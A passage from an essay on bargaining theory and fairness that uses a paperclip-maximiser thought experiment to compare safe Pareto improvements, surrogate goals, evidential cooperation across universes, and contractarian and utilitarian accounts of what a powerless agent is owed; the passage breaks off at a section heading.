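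*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) gives language-model agents opposing ethical frameworks from philosophical texts and asks them to allocate resources when no allocation can satisfy every framework. It treats fairness as something that may emerge from the agents' discussion. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), human players trading coloured chips tended to offer one chip for each chip they requested, while some agents running on GPT-4o, an older language model, generally offered more chips than they requested. It is unclear whether people would keep offering one-for-one trades to non-human negotiators that didn't share that norm.

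### Making failure less costly

Another approach is for both sides to keep their demands but try to reduce the damage when those demands clash. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how the two sides bargain that leaves both at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, studies this idea for people who send representatives to bargain for them and can't predict what the representatives will do.

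In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, published Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. It describes two AIs that each commit a successor to demanding 60% of a resource before finding out that the other has done the same. Agreeing on a fair split in advance would prevent these incompatible demands. Even advanced AIs might not manage that, but a safe Pareto improvement doesn't require them to agree on a fair split.

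One of DiGiovanni's examples is a simulated war. Both sides bargain as they would have anyway, but if they fail to agree, they simulate the war and accept the result instead of fighting. In the earlier example, a war over 100 tonnes would destroy 20 of them, and Clippy would win 80% of the time. If they simulate the war, the winner gets all 100 tonnes, so humans average 20 tonnes instead of 16 and Clippy averages 80 instead of 64. Both get a quarter more on average, and neither has to admit that its demand was unfair.

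A *surrogate goal* does something similar for threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can tell his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She is just as likely to get her way, but if she carries out the threat, Bob isn't harmed.

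They tried to make language models respond to threats against the surrogate goal in the same way as ordinary threats, and tested them on 101 scenarios. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked much worse than further training or a three-step procedure. In the three-step procedure, the model checks whether a threat is aimed at the surrogate goal, translates it into the ordinary threat it replaces, and responds to the translation without seeing the original. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

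These arrangements can backfire, because each side has less reason to moderate its demands if a failed negotiation no longer destroys 20 tonnes. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent that would otherwise have demanded 50% demands 60% because it expects its partner to accept a safe Pareto improvement. A partner that foresees this may refuse to take part. Both sides therefore have to bargain as if failure would still destroy the 20 tonnes, and each has to be able to check that the other is doing so.

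### Agreeing on how to disagree

Two sides that can't agree on a fair split may not agree on a safe Pareto improvement either. In the last example, humans and Clippy would both prefer a lottery for the 100 tonnes to a real fight, as long as Clippy's chance of winning was between 64% and 84%. Clippy would want 84% and humans would want 64%, so they would still have to agree on how to divide the 20 tonnes that a fight would destroy. If they can't, they may fight anyway.

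*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for agents that act through computer programs and can read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to the first assistant and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and the third slot is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own favourite, there is no meeting and both get 0. They could agree to use the third slot whenever this happens. Neither would then gain by being stubborn, since the third slot is worth no more to either of them than giving in.

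More generally, they show that each side can expect at least what it would get from the efficient outcome it likes least. This depends on assumptions about each side's beliefs, including that each believes the other won't bargain harder if offered a fallback. DiGiovanni has since said that part of the method needs reworking, because it offers the fallback even to agents who would bargain harder in response.

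The guarantee doesn't help with the locked store. Giving everything to either side is an efficient deal, so each side's least favourite efficient deal leaves it with nothing, which is also what it gets if the store stays locked. The guarantee matters only when failing to agree would be worse than giving in completely, as it might be if the two sides went to war and destroyed things they already owned.

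The sides may also disagree about what would happen without a deal. In the game of Chicken, if each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will pay to avoid a crash. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids this problem by replacing the game with a safer one that gives the players the same reasons to dare or swerve. The players first commit to actions and payments that will depend on what they write on two pieces of paper. Each then writes "dare" or "swerve", and they reveal their choices together.

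| What the players choose | Original game | Game on paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both dare | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) |
| First dares, second swerves | (5, 1) | (5, 3) |
| First swerves, second dares | (1, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Both swerve | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

Every payoff in the new game is half the old one plus 2.5. This changes only the unit and zero point of the payoffs, so both players should play exactly as they would have played the original game. No result is worse for either player than it was in the original, and most are better, so both can accept the new game without agreeing on who would have swerved.

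The improvement is possible because the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. Normally the second player would never do this, since swerving is always better for it. But if the first player's paper is marked "dare" and the second's is marked "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives the second 3 of its 8, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both papers are marked "dare", a lottery decides whether both players dare or both swerve.

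Humans and Clippy could treat insisting on their own idea of fairness as daring and accepting the other's as swerving. But to use this version, they would need something they could transfer to each other, such as tonnes of metal, and an unused option that produces enough to make the transfers worthwhile. The two-stock example has no such option, because the deals they are arguing over are already efficient.

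## Should the side with less at stake give way?

Humans and Clippy have nothing to compensate each other with when they divide the store, because every tonne is already part of the deal. If they have more than one dispute, though, the side that wins one can give way in another as compensation.

### Eight cents and eight paperclips

A case posted online in 2010 shows how much this can be worth. An evil but truthful being abducts a human and a paperclip maximiser from another dimension and makes them play a one-off prisoner's dilemma, like the substance S game but with the stakes much larger for humans. Without telling them, it also abducts a second human and a second maximiser, whose dilemma is much more serious for the maximiser. The table shows what each side loses, with human losses first. (The original also threatens the first human with torture and the second maximiser with changes to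 its goals.)

| | First game | Second game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 2 cents, 100 paperclips |
| Both defect | 3 billion lives, 4 paperclips | 4 cents, 200 paperclips |
| Only the human cooperates | 5 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 8 cents, 0 paperclips |
| Only the maximiser cooperates | 0 lives, 8 paperclips | 0 cents, 400 paperclips |

If everyone cooperates, humans lose 2 billion lives and 2 cents, and the maximisers lose 102 paperclips. Now suppose the side with less at stake gives way each time by cooperating while the other defects. The first maximiser loses 8 paperclips, the second human loses 8 cents, and nobody dies. Both sides do far better than under mutual cooperation.

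If the side with less at stake gives way in each game, humans lose 6 cents in the second game but save 2 billion lives in the first, relative to mutual cooperation. The maximisers lose 6 paperclips in the first game but save 100 in the second. Each side therefore does better by its own values, and nobody has to compare a life with a paperclip to see this. Deciding who has "less at stake" doesn't require a common scale either, since each side can compare its stakes in one game with its stakes in the other.

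If there were only the first game, we would have nothing to compare the maximiser's 6 paperclips with. As one commenter put it, you need more than one possible trade to define value. The second game partly serves the purpose that money serves between people. With real money, even the choice of bargaining rule may not matter. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* points out that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both split the surplus equally if both sides value money in proportion to its amount and have enough to pay for any change to the deal.

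People often give way like this without thinking about it. Another commenter said they would give up ten cents to save a stranger's life and would expect the stranger to do the same for them. But a maximiser would give way only if it expected something in return. If it never had more than 8 paperclips at stake, it would always be the one giving way, and the only argument for doing so would be a moral one, which it doesn't care about.

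### Seeing only one game

Neither pair knows about the other. The first maximiser knows only that it could lose 8 paperclips by cooperating, and critics asked why it should believe in a second game that would make up for the loss. One wrote that some entity might also torture an innocent person whenever you eat a banana, but that this possibility is no reason to give up bananas. The same critic thought that contracts solve most real prisoner's dilemmas, and that a case with no communication, repetition or knowledge of other trades was too strange to matter.

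Dilemmas with unequal payoffs aren't strange in themselves. *Fairness vs Goodness*, a forum discussion, describes an early experiment in which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times. Mutual cooperation paid one player twice as much as the other.

The main reply to the critics is that agents should choose a policy before they know which game they will face. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a human and a maximiser play the first game or the second. If both always cooperate, the maximiser loses an average of 51 paperclips and humans lose an average of a billion lives and a cent. If the side with less at stake gives way, the average losses fall to 4 paperclips and 4 cents. Both would therefore agree to give way when they have less at stake, even though only one game will take place.

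The policy can benefit the maximiser even if the coin isn't fair. The maximiser gives up 6 paperclips in the first game and saves 100 in the second, so it gains on average if the chance of the second game is more than about 6%. This weakens the objection that nobody knows whether lopsided dilemmas balance out, but the maximiser still needs some reason to think the chance is that high.

The maximiser also needs a reason to keep to the policy once it sees that it is in the first game, where giving way can no longer benefit it. Under *updateless decision theory*, an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it is in. The standard test case is *counterfactual mugging*, in which a stranger tosses a coin, it lands tails, and the stranger asks you for $100. The stranger says that if it had landed heads, you would have received $10,000, but only if you were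 the kind of person who would pay on tails. An updateless agent would pay if it believed the stranger. The critic replied that a stranger who said this in the street would almost certainly be running a scam. Defenders of giving way accepted that each player must be able to tell that the other follows such a policy. Without that assurance, the maximiser would be giving up 8 paperclips for nothing.

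### One exchange rate for every game

Armstrong's *If you don't know the name of the game* reaches a similar conclusion for bargaining. You and I can split €4 as 1–3, 2–2 or 3–1, or you can have an aircraft carrier while I get nothing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a coin toss between the carrier for you and €3 for me. But suppose we had to choose a rule before finding out which of us would be offered the carrier. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, each of us would have a 25% chance of a carrier and an average of 75 cents. If whoever is offered the carrier takes it, each of us has a 50% chance of one, which is much better.

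Armstrong generalises this. If the two sides fix an exchange rate between their utilities and choose the outcome with the largest total at that rate in every game, no other policy can be better for both sides on average. A policy that was better for both would have a larger average total, but the total is already as large as possible in every game. Conversely, any policy that can't be improved for both sides on average behaves as though it used the same exchange rate in every game.

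In the 2010 case, giving way is the best policy at any rate between 0.06 cents and about 333 million lives per paperclip, so the two sides could disagree enormously about the rate and still agree on what to do. In most disputes, which are less lopsided, each side would want a rate that favoured it, and Armstrong admits that they would have to bargain over the rate. They could use Nash's rule or a shared currency such as negentropy, and they would have to bargain only once.

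A commenter suggested splitting the rate into two parts, one to translate between the units and one for how much each party matters, and renegotiating the second for each deal. Armstrong replied that any change between deals wastes something. (The games do have to be independent. If I win a left shoe in the first, I will care much more about winning the right shoe in the second.)

Another commenter was puzzled by the result that new information can change how we pursue a bargain but apparently not what we think is fair. The commenter saw no reason why it shouldn't change both, since people invented fairness to help those with different aims cooperate. Only an old promise keeps someone in an agreement that no longer benefits them. The commenter compared such promises to lottery tickets that the two sides print and then trade with each other. The comparison seems to explain both why giving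 way can be worthwhile and why the loser might want to leave.

A fixed rate works only if the two sides agree about how likely things are. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows that when they don't, a machine acting for both should judge each side's interests by that side's own beliefs, and give more weight over time to the side whose beliefs predict events better. Suppose humans think the chance of rain is 80% and Clippy thinks it is 20%. They could agree that humans get all 100 tonnes of the material if it rains and Clippy gets them if it doesn't. Each would expect 80 tonnes on average, compared with 50 from an equal split, but one of them will end up with nothing.

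### Partners who will never meet

In a big enough universe, the other game might be happening too far away for the players ever to interact. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* is the idea that they could still cooperate. A very large universe probably contains many agents much like us, and by doing things that are good for them, we learn that they do things that are good for us. The reference page *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* traces the idea to a 2017 paper by Oesterheld.

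The easiest case is a prisoner's dilemma between two AIs running the same code. Neither can affect the other's choice, but they will almost certainly make the same one. An AI that follows *evidential decision theory* cooperates, because it can then expect the other to cooperate too. An AI that follows *causal decision theory* considers only what its choice would cause, so it defects.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) sides with causal decision theory, even when the players are similar people. It compares the dilemma to a version of Newcomb's problem. In the standard version, a predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expected you to leave behind a second box containing a small sum. The paper argues that defecting corresponds to taking both boxes and is the right choice. It assumes that neither player knows much about how the other decides, which is roughly our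 situation with civilisations we will never observe.

Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* assumes evidential decision theory, but suggests that even people who merely think the theory might be right could have reason to cooperate. Very many distant agents might be involved, so a small chance that our choices are evidence about theirs could matter a great deal.

### What the others might want

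In Treutlein's model, each universe is a player with a *type*, which covers what its inhabitants value and what they can make. Players know their own type but have only probabilities for everyone else's. A player's total value is the sum of what every universe contributes to its goals. This fits a maximiser that wants paperclips anywhere, but not someone who cares about the average happiness of all beings. The model also assumes that everyone started with the same probabilities before learning their own type, which Treutlein considers unrealistic.

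If there are a great many universes, what humans make for themselves is a negligible part of what they value. The main drawback of compromising is that it is evidence that other human-like civilisations are compromising too. Suppose each universe run by humans could produce either 100 units of human good or 300 crates of paperclips, and each run by Clippy either 300 units or 100 crates. If both sides produce what the other values in every universe, humans lose 100 units for each universe they run and gain 300 for each that Clippy runs. Humans benefit if Clippy runs more than a quarter of the universes, and Clippy benefits if humans run more than a quarter.

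Humans might also doubt that Clippy's decisions are connected to theirs. Treutlein shows that such doubts have the same effect as believing there are fewer Clippies, because agents that would do the same thing whatever humans chose don't affect what humans should choose.

Gains can shrink quickly as the other type becomes less likely. Armstrong called this a *double decrease*, because you have fewer partners and each of them helps you less. The next table applies Treutlein's formulas to two types that each think the other is equally rare. It shows the gains under Nash's rule, compared with everyone working only for themselves.

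| Chance that another universe is of the other type | Gain if value grows as the square root of resources | Gain if value grows as the logarithm of a billion units of resources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

If an agent's value is logarithmic in its resources, the first few resources matter so much that it's worth helping even an unlikely partner. Clippy values the billionth crate as much as the first, so it would need another source of gains, such as universes where paperclips are easier to make than in its own.

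### Why everyone needs the same weights

By Harsanyi's theorem, a compromise should maximise a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Treutlein adds that distant civilisations must all use the same weights. In an example he adapts from Armstrong, Clippy has 10 tonnes of material in one universe and humans have 5 in another. A tonne makes one crate of paperclips in either universe. Spending *x* tonnes on human good in a universe produces √(2*x*) units, so returns diminish. If both sides work only for themselves, Clippy gets 10 crates and humans get about 3.2 units. Under Nash's rule, each side spends 1.85 tonnes on human good and the rest on paperclips, for a total of 11.3 crates and 3.85 units.

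Suppose humans instead spend 3 tonnes on human good and Clippy spends 0.7. The total is still 11.3 crates, but human good falls to about 3.6 units, because the last tonne humans spend on it produces less than it would have in Clippy's universe. Humans and Clippy are using different exchange rates. Humans stop making paperclips when another crate would mean losing 0.4 units of human good, while Clippy continues until it would mean losing 0.85. Treutlein proves that different weights always cause this kind of waste if the set of possible results has a smooth edge. At a corner, such as the bend in the two-stock example, slightly different weights can lead to the same choice.

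This is much like Armstrong's result, with universes instead of games, and it also doesn't settle the weights. Oesterheld had suggested variance normalisation. Treutlein objects that this can make a party worse off than not cooperating. In his example, humans can give up 1 unit to bring Clippy 3 crates. Clippy can leave things as they are or do something that leaves humans 3 units and itself 1 crate worse off. Clippy would never choose the second option, so it has nothing to offer humans. But the two sides' utilities vary equally across the four results, so variance normalisation gives a crate the same weight as a unit and requires humans to make the sacrifice.

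One could argue that humans, before knowing which side they were on, would have agreed that the side with less at stake should give way. Treutlein replies that even agents who choose a policy in advance start with some beliefs, and won't join a deal unless they expect to gain given those beliefs. He therefore recommends choosing the deal first and working out the weights from it.

### A place to meet without talking

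Distant civilisations that reason similarly may still not know which deal to choose. Treutlein proves that evidential reasoners could settle on any deal that is at least as good for everyone as each working only for itself, as long as each treats its own departure from the deal as evidence that the others will depart too. They therefore need a *Schelling point*, an option that agents who can't communicate choose because they expect each other to choose it.

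He thinks Nash's rule could be one. It follows from a few plausible axioms, and also from models in which impatient players take turns making offers. Maximising a product is simple enough that many civilisations might think of it first. He also reports that searches for academic work on bargaining found more than ten times as many papers on Nash's rule as on Kalai–Smorodinsky, but concedes that this may be because Nash was more famous and published first. The number of papers on Earth is poor evidence about aliens. The rule's simplicity is better evidence, but an equal split of matter is simpler still, at least for civilisations that can agree on what to measure.

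Treutlein also prefers Nash's rule because it gives a goal more of the surplus when more parties share it. Suppose three players share a surplus and two of them want the same thing. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives their shared goal half of the surplus, while Nash's rule gives it two thirds. That was a weakness when Clippy could build a second maximiser, but it seems more reasonable across universes, because two civilisations that want paperclips each contribute a universe. In the full model, he weights each type's gain by how common the type is, so relabelling one type as two doesn't change the result.

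Some civilisations might still do better in a smaller group. In one of Treutlein's examples, each of three players gets 3 if they all work alone. The first two can get 5 each by working for each other, while the third can do little for either. Applying Nash's rule to all three gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, so the first two would rather leave. Choosing another rule doesn't always solve this. In a second example, when two players cooperate, the third loses something it got when everyone worked alone. No deal both gives all three at least what they had before and keeps those two from leaving. This is why Treutlein suggested the alternative fallback mentioned earlier.

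### Shared goods or specialised universes

Civilisations can help each other by making something they all value or by making different things for each other. A thought experiment from 2011 illustrates the first way. Ten distant civilisations have different values, and each cares about what happens on the others' worlds. A world that follows one civilisation's preferred plan scores 10 by that civilisation's values and 1 by everyone else's. A world that follows a compromise plan scores 3 by everyone's values. If all ten follow their preferred plans, each gets 10 from its own world and 9 from the rest, for a total of 19. If all compromise, each gets 30. But a civilisation that follows its preferred plan while the others compromise gets 37, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players.

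Commenters doubted that any plan could be 30% as good as the best one by everyone's standards. A plan that scores above 1.9 by each party's standards would be enough to beat the total of 19, but even that may be hard to find when one party wants only paperclips. Others worried that simulating aliens to learn their values might expose a civilisation to blackmail.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a similar problem among people. Many might value an end to factory farming, for example, but each would rather spend their own money on themselves. If they all agreed to help pay for it, they could all be better off. A paperclip maximiser has little or no such interest in common with humans.

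The 2026 proposal *Universes can specialize* suggests that each universe should make whatever it has a comparative advantage in, meaning what it can make while giving up the least of other goods. This doesn't rely on shared goods. In the earlier example, universes run by humans would make paperclips and Clippy's would make human good. If there were equally many of each, both sides would get three times as much as they would by working for themselves.

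The proposal's author concedes that the comparison with a market isn't exact, because the civilisations might instead maximise one combined utility function, and then the weights would matter again. If a crate counts for between a third of a unit and 3 units of human good, each universe specialises as before. Above 3, every universe makes paperclips, so humans would have no reason to join. Below a third, no universe makes them, so Clippy would have no reason to join.

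A market would also divide the gains according to competition, which might not seem fair. Suppose Alice, in another universe, would give a great deal for a particular QR code to exist somewhere in ours. Many people here could make it, so competition would push the price down to about the cost of making it.

Agents could also make deals from behind a *veil of ignorance*, before learning their situation. The proposal mentions one such deal, which would give each party more influence in futures where more is at stake by its own values. This applies the policy of giving way from the 2010 case to whole universes.

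Commenters on the proposal asked how anyone could know that these universes exist, and how making diamonds for strangers could bring anything in return if nothing we do affects them. The author replied that advanced civilisations could simulate one another and cooperate only with those that cooperate, and asked readers to treat the rest as conditional on this working. Anthony DiGiovanni thought people working on the subject already treated specialising as a starting point. Another researcher, Emery Cooper, expected specialisation but also thought shared goods would matter a great deal, since groups of complex minds are good according to many value systems, and these systems are partly compatible.

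One reader couldn't see how they would benefit from goods that could never reach them. The reply was that the proposal works only for agents that care what happens in other universes. This excludes the paperclip maximiser in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, which wants paperclips only in its own universe.

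## Is a fair share owed to a party whose goals we think worthless?

So far Clippy has nearly always had something to offer or withhold, such as a key, an army, or a distant universe where it might make what humans want. Suppose instead that humans hold both keys to the store, and that Clippy has nothing to offer, can't retaliate, has no allies, and feels nothing. Humans then have no self-interested reason to share. If they still ought to leave Clippy some of the metal, it can only be because they owe it a share.

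The same question came up in a forum discussion about how AIs should divide things with each other. Participants liked the idea of an AI that rejects unfair offers even when doing so leaves it worse off, but this protects only agents that get an offer they can reject. One participant thought that if Alice decides alone and Bob can't punish her, she should probably still consider fairness. But an AI built on that principle would routinely have to do favours for random aliens. Another participant understood why you might commit to fairness if you expected onlookers to punish unfairness, or didn't know which side of the game you would be on, but wasn't sure they wanted an AI to be fair to "an alien paperclipper that can't retaliate".

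### Fairness as a bargain

David Gauthier would not find it odd to owe a share to something that feels nothing. His *Morals by Agreement* starts with the problem that when people each pursue their own interest directly, they often all end up worse off than they could have been, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Rational people would therefore agree to limit what they do, and for Gauthier those limits are morality. Moore, in *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality*, quotes Gauthier's claim that we can derive morality, as a "rational constraint", from non-moral premises about rational choice.

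None of those premises is about feelings. One critic imagines a machine that isn't conscious but is useful to cooperate with, and that strongly prefers you not to take gummy bears into a certain patch of desert. On Gauthier's view, your reason for leaving the gummy bears at home is the same kind of reason as your reason for not beating up a homeless man. The critic thinks this is wrong about the homeless man, because the reason not to beat him up is what it would do to him, not what you might lose by being the sort of person who does it.

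Clippy does well under this theory if it holds a key. Gauthier's rule for dividing gains is a version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which would give Clippy about 276 crates. Clippy gets nothing if it has no key, and humans would get nothing if Clippy held both keys.

The same critic makes the point with two men, Big and Little. Each can create one happy day for himself or two for the other, so both would gain by helping each other. But Big can also create three happy days for himself by burning Little alive. If Big cares only about himself, nothing in Gauthier's theory rules this out. Gauthier's ban on preying on other bargainers doesn't protect Little, because it applies only to people who intend to cooperate, and Big gains more by burning Little than by cooperating with him.

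In *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, Cohen (2016) argues that contractarian theories are more inclusive than their critics, and sometimes Gauthier himself, suggest. He thinks they can require decent treatment for many animals, and can give some beings more moral standing than others. Animals could get such treatment if, for example, people who care about them bargained on their behalf. That wouldn't help a powerless Clippy unless one of the bargainers cared about paperclips.

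On Gauthier's theory, humans owe the paperclip maximiser a share only if they stand to gain from its cooperation. He does expect people to honour the bargain later, even when they would gain by breaking it, which goes beyond ordinary prudence. But he offers no separate reason to give anything to the powerless.

### Taking power out of the bargain

John Rawls objected to this use of bargaining theory in *Justice as Fairness* (1958), writing that "to each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness". His example was the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite's division of playing time between two musicians who can hear each other. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather they both played at once than that neither did. Luke, a pianist, would rather neither played than both. Luke therefore has more to lose if the talks break down, and Braithwaite gave Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17. Rawls points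 out that if Matthew were a drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, the same analysis would let him play whenever he liked.

His remedy is to have people agree on principles before they know the circumstances in which they will apply them. Each would choose as if an enemy were going to assign them their place. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls puts them behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know their talents or even their conception of the good. Someone who might turn out to want only paperclips would be unlikely to agree to a rule that gave paperclip makers nothing. In the single-resource example, two parties behind the veil would presumably settle on 50 tonnes each, whichever was stronger.

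Clippy might not benefit much from this. If every human counts as a party, Clippy is one of about eight billion, and an equal share of 100 tonnes is 12.5 milligrams, about an eightieth of a one-gram paperclip.

It also isn't clear that Clippy belongs behind the veil. Rawls's 1958 paper counts business firms, churches and teams as "persons" for some purposes, and a firm feels nothing, so feelings may not be essential. But he assumes that the parties are roughly equal in power, which a Clippy without a key isn't. He also expects them to accept moral principles even when this disadvantages them, and suspects that someone whose moral judgements always matched their interests would have no morality. Clippy's judgements would always match its interests in this way. It can follow a fair rule while doing so leads to more paperclips, and can even bind itself in advance, but it can't regard itself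 as obliged to follow the rule.

If Clippy can't understand fairness, that looks like a good reason not to trust it. It is a weaker reason to give Clippy nothing, since we don't usually think babies lose their share because they can't understand fairness. But we have other reasons to care about babies, and most of these depend on what can happen to them.

In T. M. Scanlon's version of the contract, which relies on reasons instead of ignorance, an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for unforced agreement. Darwall explains in *Contractualism, Root and Branch* that a person's welfare matters in this theory because they could reasonably reject an argument that gave it no weight. Clippy can reject a principle that leaves it with nothing, but it is harder to say why that would be reasonable. According to an article in Politika, Scanlon's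 theory covers only the demands we make of each other on our own behalf. Clippy's complaint would be that the world will contain fewer paperclips, and unless that is bad for Clippy, the complaint is made on behalf of the paperclips rather than Clippy itself.

A simpler reading gives Clippy moral standing. The basic case in *Contractualism on animals*, a set of lecture notes, is that contracts like Rawls's and Scanlon's seem to give moral standing to all rational agents and only to them. On that reading, humans owe fair terms to a paperclip maximiser but not to a cow. Scanlon can say that cruelty to cows is wrong on other grounds, because he doesn't claim that his theory covers all of morality. But it would still be strange if Clippy, which can't suffer, had a right to half the store while a cow, which can, had to rely on those other grounds.

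### Can paperclips be good for Clippy?

Whether Clippy can complain on its own behalf depends on what well-being is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of well-being into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories. On hedonist theories, only pleasure and pain affect well-being, so a Clippy that feels nothing can't do well or badly. Objective lists contain things such as friendship and knowledge, and few people would add paperclips. Only desire theories make paperclips good for Clippy, because Clippy wants them.

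*The Elements of Well-Being* uses strange desires to cast doubt on desire theories of well-being. Someone might want, for its own sake, to have a saucer of mud, to count every blade of grass along a street, or to turn on as many radios as possible. Intuitively, getting these things would be no benefit in itself. The grass counter comes from Rawls, who accepted that counting grass could be this man's good. But Rawls's man enjoys counting, unlike Clippy, which doesn't enjoy anything.

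A utilitarian who wants to maximise total well-being and thinks well-being requires feeling therefore owes Clippy nothing. If humans have both keys, this utilitarian picks (650, 0). If Clippy has one, the utilitarian would still like to give it as little as it will accept, perhaps 2 tonnes of metal for a result of (648, 4). A utilitarian who counts desires would have to include Clippy's, but would need an exchange rate between paperclips and human good, which nobody has found.

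Giving Clippy feelings wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because what makes it better off could still differ greatly from what it would accept as its share. Suppose every new paperclip gave Clippy a little pleasure. A hedonist might find it easier to adjust Clippy's mind so that it felt the pleasure without the paperclips. Clippy would resist this, because it wants paperclips and has no interest in pleasure.

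### Being nicer than Clippy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) thinks we can owe something to an agent's preferences directly. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, he objects to the idea that humans and paperclip maximisers differ only in what they want to fill the universe with. He argues that nice people give other agents' preferences some weight in their own right. If you woke up in an alien civilisation and were strong enough to kill everyone, the fact that the aliens didn't want to die would itself be a reason not to kill them. He doesn't think we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, because that would include those of sadists. But he does think we should respect agents with different values, not enslave them, and help them when this takes little sacrifice.

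Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who like paperclips. They obey the law, are kind to their neighbours, and spend their spare money on paperclips, which they stack in boxes in their backyards. Most liberals would say this is their own business, like collecting stamps or listening to noise music. Wanting to stop them would be what he calls a *meddling preference*, a preference about what other people do with things that are properly theirs.

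A commenter wasn't sure how much of this tolerance was for the paperclips. Human enthusiasts would have favourite brands and rival sects that scorned each other, and they would still care somewhat about friends and physical comfort. Their great-grandchildren might want something else. Some of the example's appeal may come from these features, which Clippy lacks.

Carlsmith considers the objection that the AIs we are tolerating might not be sentient, and says he is unusually open to respecting them anyway. He doubts that our present concept of consciousness is sound enough to carry so much moral weight. He also imagines aliens who deny that humans are "schmonscious" because our brains lack some mechanism they consider essential. We wouldn't want them to treat us as objects for that reason. Tolerance also developed partly to help agents with different aims live together, and it can do that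 whether or not they feel anything.

One reader thought that this mixed up two claims: that we should be careful with all beings if we're unsure which are sentient, and that sentience may be the wrong test even when we know. The reader thought most of Carlsmith's arguments were about uncertainty, and couldn't see how something that really lacked consciousness could matter morally. This criticism seems right for the Clippy in this example, since we have assumed that it feels nothing. Caution would be a good reason to give something to a real AI that resembled it. The argument from living together still applies to an unfeeling agent, but it is partly prudential, so it has less force when the agent can't cause trouble.

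Clippy may get no share even if its preferences deserve some weight. Suppose humans own the whole store and count each crate as worth a fixed amount of human good. A tonne of metal makes either one unit of human good or two crates, so humans keep everything if a crate counts for less than half a unit, and hand over all the metal if it counts for slightly more. Clippy does better in the single-resource example if humans have no use for more than 10 tonnes, because any weight at all then gives it the other 90. This fits Carlsmith's suggestion of helping when it requires little sacrifice, but Clippy's share then depends far more on what humans need than on what Clippy deserves.

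Tolerance also does more to protect what people already own than to divide what nobody owns yet. Carlsmith imagines that the paperclip sect becomes the richest and most powerful group on Earth by honest means, and that most of the future's resources go into paperclips. He would regard this as a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it would be a very different sort of wrong from murder, more like losing a race to settle empty land.

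Wei Dai objected that humans should wait, because they can hand over some of the universe later if they conclude that they owe it to agents with other values, but they may not be able to get it back once they have given it away. Carlsmith replied that the same argument would allow a small group of programmers to keep power from the rest of humanity. Dai thought the cases differed, partly because other people would distrust the programmers and fight them. A powerless paperclip maximiser can't fight, and waiting would hardly hurt it. If the future lasts a billion years and the maximiser values paperclips by how long they exist, it loses only a millionth of the total by receiving its share a thousand years late.

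### Becoming a person to get more

Many people would give Clippy's gains some weight, but less than those of a being with feelings. A forum post from 2010 suggests how this compromise could go wrong. Thought experiments often stipulate that the other agent isn't a person, so that readers can ignore its interests. But if you care about persons and the other agent doesn't, it could turn itself into one purely to influence you, without giving up anything it values.

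The same trick would work on any rule that gives larger shares to those who matter more. The weighted version of Nash's rule raises each side's gain to the power of its weight before multiplying. If humans have a weight of 1 and an unfeeling Clippy has a weight of a quarter, humans get 80 tonnes in the single-resource example and Clippy gets 20. If Clippy could become a person with a weight of 1, it would get 50, so it would be willing to use up to 30 tonnes to acquire feelings.

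A commenter doubted that an agent could become a person without using any resources, since the change is much more complex than the words suggest. That may be true, but the change would still be worthwhile if the agent gained more than it used, and with a galaxy at stake it could gain a lot. The post avoids the problem by stipulating that neither agent cares whether the other is a person. This is fine for a thought experiment, but as another commenter replied, most people do care.

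This is harder to deal with than lying about preferences, because at the end there really is a person who wants paperclips. Humans could announce that they will ignore any change made after the talks begin, but then they would be ignoring someone who can now suffer. A better response might be to separate what we owe to persons from how we divide the gains. Humans would owe the new Clippy protection from pain, and perhaps company if it wanted any, but no extra metal. That would remove most of Clippy's incentive to change, unless it designs the person to be miserable without paperclips.

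The standard bargaining rules don't have this problem, because the shares they assign don't depend on who is a person. The shares also don't depend on what the gains are, which looked like a serious fault when we compared lives with staples, but means that nobody can get more by becoming something else.

### Trading with a cause you don't share

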